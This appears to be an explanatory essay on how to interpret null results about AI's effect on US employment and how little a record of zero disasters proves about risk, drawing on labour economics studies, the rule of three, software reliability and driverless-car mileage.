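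"No effect on employment" can mean that nobody lost a job, or that as many people gained jobs as lost them. Flat total employment can support the second claim but provides little evidence about the first, and the two outcomes may affect the people concerned very differently.

Trade with China is the best-known example. US unemployment averaged 5.6% in 1990 and 4.6% in 2007, while imports from China grew enormously. Someone who looked only at unemployment might well have concluded that the imports did American workers no harm. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared local labour markets instead. Areas that had specialised in goods China was beginning to export came under far more pressure from the national rise in imports than areas that had not. American demand also affects imports, so they used Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase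 that came from China's own growth.

In the more exposed areas, imports raised unemployment, reduced wages and led people to leave the labour force. They accounted for about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same economists, found that employment and income per head in those areas were still depressed in 2019, nearly a decade after the growth in import competition had levelled off.

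Local losses do not show that trade with China made the country as a whole poorer. Consumers everywhere could buy cheaper goods, and Autor, Dorn and Hanson consider those benefits alongside the local costs in *The China shock*. The national unemployment rate was the wrong measure for detecting losses that were severe in some towns and absent in others.

### Effects that arrive late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity, or output per hour of work, had been growing slowly since the early 1970s, although businesses were buying more and more computers.

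Economists disagreed about what to conclude. Paul Krugman wrote in 1993 that either the technology was less impressive than people thought or its effect had yet to come, and leaned towards the first explanation. In Louis Uchitelle's *Measured in Productivity Gains, The Computer Is a Disappointment* (*New York Times*, 8 December 1996), the Princeton economist Alan Krueger called the hope that computers would restore the old growth rates "a pipe dream".

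The official estimate of U.S. productivity growth for 1996 rose from 0.8% at first to 1.9% a year later and 2.7% by 2007, according to *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007). Using their own broader measure, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh estimate that productivity grew 1.49% a year from 1973 to 1995 and 2.70% a year from 1995 to 2000. They attribute almost 80% of the increase to information technology.

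The sceptics were roughly right about the past but wrong about what would follow. The effect was delayed partly because computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much for most of the 1980s. One estimate put them at less than 1% of all inputs to production between 1980 and 1992. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists this explanation first, and it is another case of dilution. Firms also had to reorganise their work and train people before computers were of much use to them.

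RAND and Brookings have both published analyses that expect a similar lag with AI. That is a good reason not to treat today's flat figures as a forecast, but it is not evidence that an effect is coming, because people could also say "not yet" about a technology that will never have one. The argument is worth little unless its proponents say what they expect to see and by when. The computer precedent is also less clear than people sometimes suggest. Productivity grew even faster from 2000 to 2005, at 3.09% a year, but Jorgenson and colleagues attribute only 24% of the improvement over the 1973–95 rate to information technology.

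### Flat compared with what?

An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause. Economists call what would have happened the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. People who cite a flat total as evidence of no effect are assuming that it would have been flat anyway.

The November 2026 figures show how unreliable that assumption can be. The economy lost 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0%. One economist whom Rainey quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because he thought most people who wanted work already had it.

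Economists judge a figure like this against estimates of break-even job growth, the number of new jobs a month that would keep the unemployment rate steady. Wolfers says about 100,000 was normal for decades, but retirement and the fall in immigration have reduced it. Nobody knows by how much, and the estimates he collects run from 77,000 a month (Kansas City Fed) to slightly below zero (Dallas Fed). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Welcome to the new zero*, gives the Dallas figure as an average of −3,000 for the last five months of 2025.

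Differences in dates may explain part of that gap, but 80,000 jobs a month adds up to 960,000 over a year. The doubling of unemployment in the dilution example would put about 255,000 people out of work in a labour force of 170 million. An effect several times that size could still be smaller than the disagreement about how many jobs the economy needed to create.

National statistics can also mislead people who want to claim an effect. Productivity may rise because a new technology lets people produce more, or because firms have cut hours faster than output. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that recent US productivity growth looks more like the growth after the financial crisis, when firms cut hours faster than output, than like the computer boom of the 1990s.

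### The minimum wage dispute

One way to estimate a counterfactual is to find a similar place where the policy did not change. Krueger had done this with David Card in *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), the study that began the modern argument over minimum wages. Standard theory predicted that employers would hire fewer people if the law made them pay more. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change.

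Average employment in the New Jersey restaurants rose from 20.4 full-time equivalent workers to 21.0, while in Pennsylvania it fell from 23.3 to 21.2. By this comparison, the higher wage had, if anything, added nearly three jobs per restaurant. But most of that difference comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on the assumption that New Jersey's restaurants would have shrunk similarly without the new law.

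Much of the later dispute has been about which comparison to trust. David Neumark and William Wascher collected payroll records from restaurants in the two states and reported in 2000 that employment in New Jersey had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied with official payroll data that showed little or no effect. In 2010 Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and found no loss of jobs. They argued that earlier national studies had found losses because states that raised their minimum wages were already on different employment trends. Doruk Cengiz and colleagues (2019) counted jobs by hourly wage around 138 state increases. They found that the number of jobs lost below the new minimum roughly equalled the number gained at or just above it.

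National employment totals cannot show whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, because the effect could be too small to detect. If 5% of workers earn the minimum wage and 2% of them lose their jobs because of a rise, total employment falls by only 0.1%.

Alan Manning's 2021 review, *The Elusive Employment Effect of the Minimum Wage*, concludes that researchers easily find a rise in wages but have struggled to find a clear loss of jobs. The rise in wages shows that the laws did change what employers paid. It is weaker evidence that the studies could detect a small loss of jobs, because data that show a 10% rise in pay may not show a 1% fall in employment. Neumark still disagrees with Manning's conclusion. He and Peter Shirley reported in 2022 that nearly 80% of the estimated employment effects in American studies were negative.

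Both could be right if the typical effect is a small loss. The research best supports the claim that the minimum wage increases governments have introduced have not destroyed jobs on the scale many economists once expected. Manning himself accepts that a high enough minimum wage would reduce employment, and studies of modest increases cannot show how high that is.

### People whom the figures leave out

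A statistic can miss an effect because it doesn't count the people affected. Beech (2026) explains in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that the US unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and have looked for one in the past month. It leaves out anyone who has stopped looking, and it counts as employed anyone who wants full-time work but has only a few hours a week.

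Suppose that 150,000 people lose their jobs in a labour force of 100 million, of whom 4 million are already unemployed. The unemployment rate rises from 4.00% to 4.15% if they all look for work, but only to 4.01% if none of them do.

Something similar may have happened in November 2026. The survey found only 22,000 more people in work than in October, but the labour force had shrunk by 178,000, so the number of unemployed fell by about 200,000. Some of those who left will have retired or emigrated, and others may have given up on finding a job, but the unemployment rate is the same whatever their reasons for leaving.

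National statistics are particularly likely to miss people who were never hired. A company that stops recruiting graduates has dismissed no one, so it issues no layoff notices. The graduates usually cannot claim unemployment benefits because they have not recently had a job, so they do not appear in the weekly count of claims. They count as unemployed while they look for work, but not if they give up or return to full-time study and stop looking. Total employment is lower than it would have been, but knowing that requires an estimate of what it would have been if the company had kept hiring.

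Employers can also cut workers' hours without cutting staff. Ekaterina Jardim and colleagues (2017) estimated that hours in low-wage jobs fell by about 9% when Seattle raised its minimum wage to $13 an hour. Critics thought this estimate was too high because the data left out businesses with several locations. Checking hours was still sensible, because a study of headcount alone would miss cuts in the hours of people who kept their jobs.

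### Comparing groups, and the case for totals

Comparing the people most affected with everyone else avoids this dilution. In the earlier example, the effect on the 5% is 3 points, 20 times the effect on the national rate. These people make up only a twentieth of the survey sample, so chance variation in their unemployment rate is larger, but only by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. The threshold for a significant monthly change in their rate would be roughly 0.9 points, and a rise of 3 points would be well above it.

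The survey is less able to detect changes in smaller groups. For a group that makes up 0.1% of workers, the threshold for detection would be more than 6 percentage points, so even a doubling from 3% to 6% would probably go undetected. For this reason, Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, considers the survey unsuitable for studying workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations such as programming.

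Comparing industries can also reveal an effect before it shows up in the national figures. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* reports that between 1990 and 1996, while economists were still puzzling over Solow's remark, productivity grew by 5.7% a year in manufacturing industries that used computers heavily and by 2.6% in the rest. This suggests that computers raised productivity, but industries that were growing quickly for other reasons may also have bought more computers. Studies of AI and jobs have the same problem. Brookings points out that the occupations most exposed to AI may also differ from others in pandemic over-hiring, ease of remote work and reliance on immigrant workers.

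Even a comparison free of such problems measures only a difference between groups. Suppose that 1,000 jobs move from one town to another. The first town has lost 1,000 jobs relative to its starting point but 2,000 relative to its neighbour, and the country has lost none. An economist who scaled up the gap between the towns to a national figure would report a large loss that never happened. The national total correctly shows no loss because it includes the jobs that the second town gained.

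The total is also the relevant number for many decisions. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, and a finance ministry forecasting income tax receipts cares mainly about total earnings. If losses in one industry match gains in another, "no net effect" may be all they need to know. It would be little help to a government deciding whether to pay for retraining in the towns that lost their factories.

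Comparisons between more and less exposed groups understate an effect that reaches everyone. If a technology eliminates 5% of jobs in the more exposed half of the economy and 3% in the other half, the difference between the halves is 2 percentage points, but the national loss is 4%. If both halves lose 5%, the comparison shows no effect. Autor and colleagues could measure the effect of Chinese imports so clearly because the imports affected some towns much more than others. If every firm adopted a technology at about the same time, there would be no unaffected group to compare with, and economists would have to go back to the national total and argue about what it would have been without the technology.

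## Does the evidence show that AI has had no effect on employment?

To look for an effect of AI on employment, economists usually rank occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is already doing. Programmers and customer service staff score high, while cooks and lifeguards score close to zero. Economists then check whether the highly exposed occupations have fared worse than the less exposed ones since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

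Several well-known studies have found little or no effect, but they measured different things. One looked at the mix of occupations, another at unemployment, and another at the pay and hours of people who use chatbots. An effect that one study would have detected could easily have been missed by the others, yet people tend to cite them together as if they all supported the same claim.

### The mix of occupations

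The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, published one of the best-known null results in October 2025. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers reason that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. Over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the shares of US workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly moved, and the unemployed did not come increasingly from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

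The Lab has kept updating the analysis. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the Lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear link between AI's arrival and shifts in the mix of occupations.

The researchers admit that their method might miss a small effect, though it would detect a very large one. They don't quantify this, but a rough calculation shows how many people a missed effect could involve. Suppose that a quarter of workers have highly exposed jobs. If AI eliminates 2% of those jobs and the people who held them move to less exposed ones, the exposed share falls from 25% to 24.5%, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary drift over three years. In a labour force of 170 million, 850,000 people would have changed occupation because of AI.

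### Unemployment in the most exposed jobs

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a null result and, unusually, estimated how large an effect they could have detected.

They first built a measure of exposure from what people do with Claude. They took the tasks that make up about 800 occupations and kept those that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast. A task counted as covered if people used Claude for it at work often enough, with full weight if Claude did the task alone and half weight if it assisted a person. They then averaged coverage across the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, while 30% of workers were in occupations with no coverage.

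They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure, using the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, so a slowdown that hits both equally does not affect the result. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

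Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could have detected a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. They compare this with two scenarios. In the first, a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers would double from 3% to 6%, as the national rate doubled between 2007 and 2009. In the second, the most exposed tenth of all workers would lose their jobs, raising unemployment in that quarter from 3% to 43% and the national rate from 4% to 13%. Neither has happened, and they would have clearly seen either one in their data.

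The most exposed quarter of a labour force of 170 million is about 42 million workers, so a rise of 1 percentage point in their unemployment rate would put some 425,000 of them out of work. The paper calls its 1-point figure a ballpark estimate based on the confidence interval. If that figure is half the width of a 95% interval, a true rise of 1 point would be statistically significant only about half the time, and a rise would have to reach 1.4 points to be significant 80% of the time. A rise of 0.3 points, or roughly 130,000 people, would be significant about 9% of the time. The null result is therefore almost no evidence against a rise of that size, with a likelihood ratio of 1.04.

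The paper also acknowledges two limits of its design. The design would miss a rise in unemployment that affected exposed and unexposed jobs equally. It also cannot count young people looking for a first job in the exposed group, because they have no previous occupation for the survey to record.

For this reason they also measured hiring. Each month a steady 2% or so of people aged 22 to 25 started a new job in an unexposed occupation. From 2024 the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, hiring of this age group into exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 saw no such fall.

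### People and firms that use chatbots

Exposure measures where AI could be used, which can be a poor guide to where it is used. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead asked workers about their use of AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, journalism and teaching. Statistics Denmark could match every answer to official records of that person's monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

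The study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after chatbots arrived, and did the same for workplaces that encouraged their use. The estimated effects on earnings and hours all centred on zero, and the confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 2%. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day and reported large gains in productivity. An earlier version, from 2025, had put the limit at 1%. The higher limit does not mean that an effect had appeared in the meantime, but the study no longer excludes an average change in earnings of 1.5%.

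The study did find that chatbots had changed some people's work. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Too few people changed occupation to affect the average.

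This study puts a clearer limit on the size of AI's effect on jobs than any other null result, but it is also among the most dated because its records stop two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Young workers

The main evidence against a blanket claim of no effect comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of American firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The shortfall was 15% when they first measured it, with data to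 July 2025.

The decline came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or be dismissed. It was also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude as an aid.

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and for them the data come close to supporting a claim of no effect. Among workers aged 35 to 40, the estimated difference between the most and least exposed occupations is 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1. The 95% interval excludes a gap of more than about 6 points in either direction.

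Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree with the Budget Lab that AI has not caused widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms they studied rose by 6%, and employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 4%. The shortfall they found among young workers in exposed occupations is consistent with this because it amounts to at most about 1.2% of all the jobs in the data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them had jobs in the two most exposed groups of occupations.

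It is much less clear how much of the 19% to attribute to AI, and the paper presents its findings as descriptive. The most serious difficulty is education. In the main regression, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work brought it to 8 points, with a standard error of 5.7. The 95% interval therefore runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3, which includes both no gap and the full 18 points.

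Adjusting for education might be a mistake, though. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, it will hurt graduates most, and the adjustment will remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. The adjustment is right if something else happened to graduates, such as poorer teaching during the pandemic. These possibilities are hard to separate with the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

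The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's interval, −5.5 to +1.1, excludes a national gap as large as ADP's, so 19% should not be used as a figure for the whole country. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, and a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for some of it. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so young people may have found jobs at small firms that the records don't cover.

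Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving it, which counts against AI as the cause. However, a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work later, or because its customers now use a chatbot instead. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters would miss both effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation and market-wide effects among the weaknesses of such comparisons, and note that firms choose whether to adopt. They could not make the comparison because ADP removes the names of firms. They did find the steepest decline in the states where people use Claude most, but those states presumably differ in many other ways.

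*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) has the most recent data. It covers Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, and compares their unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with the previous four summers. Summer is a good time to look because new graduates are searching for work then, and their unemployment rate is usually almost 2 points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate did not spike in 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. There was still no significant increase when the analysis included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which added nearly 2 points to the rate.

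A finding of "no significant increase" does not establish how large an increase could have occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey reaches 3,000 recent graduates over a summer and 8% are unemployed. The standard error of the difference between two such summers is about 0.7 points, so unemployment would have to rise by 2 points, from 8% to 10%, for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Using several earlier summers for comparison would make somewhat smaller rises detectable. A study this size could rule out a collapse in graduate hiring, but it could miss a problem that graduates would consider serious.

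Unemployment may also be the wrong measure. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop is not unemployed, but the payroll data would include one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation. Both studies could therefore be right about the same people.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Other researchers have compared white-collar employment with its earlier trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and the policy group RAISE US that the American economy would have had about 33.4 million white-collar jobs in November 2026 if white-collar employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. It had about 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. As with young workers, the researchers attribute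 the gap to people employers never hired.

The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the shortfall of 1.5 million depends on the growth path assumed. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, extends the faster growth of 2015–19 and gets a shortfall about twice as large, though it may define white-collar work differently. A slower path would shrink the shortfall, which would disappear if underlying growth since 2019 had been, for whatever reason, about 0.7 percentage points a year below the 2005–19 trend.

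The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for the whole shortfall. Employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so it cannot have caused the peak. Output in these industries has kept growing with fewer staff. This fits with AI making workers more productive, but it also fits with firms having hired too many people during the pandemic and slowly letting the number fall. The institute's researchers name pandemic hiring and higher interest rates as possible causes.

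### Other explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate for young workers changed only from 17.9 points to 17.8. They concede that their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may be inaccurate for office jobs. The gap kept widening after interest rates had stopped rising and begun to fall, which is perhaps better evidence that interest rates don't explain it.

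Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. Exposed occupations, many of which people could do from home, did unusually well in 2020. By the middle of that year, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 13 points higher, relative to the least exposed fifth, than in 2018–19. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall look like a return to normal, which was complete by November 2022. The other 17 took it well below its 2018–19 level, where a correction for over-hiring should have stopped. Leaving out technology firms, which hired especially heavily, makes little difference.

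Many recent graduates say AI has made it harder to get a job, but economists are less sure (Gaines, 2026, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*). One reason for doubt is that the decline began before ChatGPT. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* finds that recent graduates' lead in employment over other workers peaked at 12.1 points in the summer of 2021, had shrunk by 0.6 points when ChatGPT appeared, and shrank by another point in the following year. This timing rules out AI as the original cause, but it does not show that AI had no effect later. The decline did speed up, although 2023 seems early for chatbots to have changed hiring much.

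The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young people with and without degrees. Unemployment rose in both groups over the last three years, although those without degrees are much less exposed to AI. A weak job market hurts anyone looking for a first job, so AI need not be the main cause. But AI could still have made matters worse for graduates, in which case their unemployment should have risen more. Fairlie and Wu compared the increases for 2026 and found no significant difference.

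Remote work is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from AI, because many of the same jobs are suited to both. Beginners may be harder to train if experienced staff work from home. Fairlie and Wu found some link between graduate unemployment in 2026 and how easily people can do an occupation remotely. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and employment. In the ADP data, by contrast, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap for young workers only from 18 points to 15.

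A good alternative explanation removes a reason for thinking that AI affected employment, though people sometimes treat it as proof that AI had no effect. To support that claim, a researcher would have to account for the alternatives and then show that the remaining effect is small. For young workers, the interval for the remaining effect still runs from −19 to +3 points.

### How quickly a null result dates

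Studies of AI lose their relevance faster than drug trials do, because AI keeps changing and a drug stays the same. The Danish records cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, when most of the people using them had only just started. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effects on graduates to be detectable. If they are right, earlier studies of graduates were almost certain to find no effect, and their results are only weak evidence about how AI affects employment once it is widely used.

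AI use could still grow a lot. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Anthropic found people using Claude for only 33%. If AI had already raised unemployment in these jobs by 0.9 percentage points, a study whose smallest detectable rise is 1 point would probably report no effect. If unemployment rises in proportion to use, the rise would reach about 2.6 points once people used AI for 94% of tasks.

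The effect may not be proportional. Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb on jobs in which every task is essential to the result. In such a job, AI might have no effect on employment until it can help with all the tasks. Employment could then change suddenly after years of correct null results. The effect also depends on how firms use AI. The Budget Lab researchers noted in 2025 that about half of the conversations in Claude's chat product involved assisting people, while 77% of the tasks that businesses ran through its programming interface involved automation. They thought the larger risk to jobs would come from firms redesigning whole workflows.

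A long average can also hide a recent change. If unemployment among exposed workers rose by 3 percentage points for the last three months of a three-year study, the three-year average would rise by only 0.25 points. Anyone who cites a null result about AI should therefore give the dates the data cover as well as the publication date.

None of these studies tests a claim about the future, and people who make such claims rely on other arguments. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 and for longer. He still expects plenty of painful disruption, and advises readers not to trust predictions made with high confidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could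 push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Today's low unemployment rate counts against the early end of that period, but the period does not end until 2030.

### What data would help

Economists who disagree about the results want much the same data. The Brookings article asks Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the other large developers to publish how individuals and businesses use their models. It found little correlation between the jobs AI could affect and the jobs in which people were using Claude. But Claude is especially popular with programmers, so it is impossible to tell from one company's figures how much of that mismatch is real.

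Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent records that cover every worker and include age and occupation. These would show whether young people missing from ADP's client firms have found similar jobs elsewhere. Linking such records to each firm's use of AI, as the Danish researchers did, would also let economists check whether hiring fell first at the firms that automated most. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest following recent graduates qualified in fields exposed to AI, whom current statistics miss if they never get a first job.

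As of December 2026, common claims about AI and American jobs stand as follows.

| Claim | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No mass unemployment so far | Supported | The national rate was 4.0% in November, and a rise from 3% to 6% in the most exposed jobs would have been visible |
| No effect on unemployment in exposed jobs | Open | Rises of less than about 1 point could have escaped detection |
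| Young workers in exposed jobs have done as well as other young workers | Contradicted, at least at larger firms | ADP's records show a 19% shortfall, though national surveys show a much smaller gap |
| AI has had no effect on young workers | Open | Education, remote work and earlier trends may explain some or all of the shortfall |
| AI has eliminated 1.5 million white-collar jobs | Open | The number depends on the assumed trend, and the decline has other possible causes |
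| No effect in future | Open | Existing studies cover earlier models and lower levels of use |

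## How much does a record without disasters show about the chance of one?

The only record for estimating the risk of a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe is a number of years without one. That record is evidence that the risk is low, but a short calculation shows that it is usually weaker than it sounds.

### The rule of three

Suppose that an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials, such as operations or years. The chance that all n trials pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a long clean run would be surprising, so the run limits how high p can plausibly be. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

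(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compares two contrast agents, substances that make organs show up on a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk. That limit is twelve times the old agent's risk. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old, the chance of seeing no reaction in 167 patients would still have been 78%. Eypasch,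 Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications.

The same arithmetic works for years.

| Record | 95% risk bound |
|---|---|
| 4 years since ChatGPT's release without an AI catastrophe | 53% a year |
| 81 years without a nuclear attack | 3.6% a year |
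| 300,000 years without a natural disaster that wiped out humanity | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 3 million uneventful years | 1 in a million a year |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation for fewer than about 30 trials. A yearly risk of 3.6% would make a nuclear attack almost certain within a century, yet 81 years without one are barely enough to rule out a risk that high. Showing that a yearly risk is below one in a million would require a record without disasters about ten times as long as our species has existed.

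The table's 53% is an upper bound on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, not an estimate of it. The record alone cannot exclude lower figures. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the risk after n trials with no events. They apply it to a hospital where about 0.4% of feeding tubes had led to a serious complication. After the hospital introduced an X-ray check, staff inserted 125 tubes with no known complications. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the new risk, while their formula estimates it at 0.32%, which they take as a sign that the check helped. This is weak evidence, because even without any improvement there was a 61% chance of inserting 125 tubes in a row with no serious complication.

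Using the upper limit, supposedly the conservative choice, can also make a danger look smaller. When Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, hers was the first positive result in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 babies. If the false-positive rate was at its rule-of-three limit, the chance that she had the disorder was less than 2%. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate, it was 5%.

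### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into this limit when computers began to control aircraft. Critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that such an extreme figure is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But by the rule of three, showing from tests alone that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours without a failure.

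In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once, and that with 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from test results for a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed its bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have become reliable enough after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

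Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion should give it even odds of running for another 1,000, far short of a billion. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they add that fast computers now let engineers simulate far more hours of operation. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the results can detect a failure.

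Some people argued that, since nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators were right to accept good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice does not guarantee such reliability. They would rather admit to limited confidence than stretch the evidence, and they treat whether to use the system anyway as a political decision about acceptable risk.

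### Driverless cars

In the United States about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had covered 1.3 million miles at the time.

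Fleets have since grown much larger than 100 cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would have passed 275 million miles in July and driven roughly 350 million by early December.

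That is not enough to settle the question, because the 275-million-mile figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's main safety comparison groups fatal crashes with serious injuries, so it does not show whether the fleet had any deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo would need 44 years to drive that far at its current pace.

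### Safety tests on AI models

AI companies look for dangerous behaviour by sending a model prompts designed to provoke it, a practice known as red-teaming. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how much a company can conclude from a record with no harmful answers.

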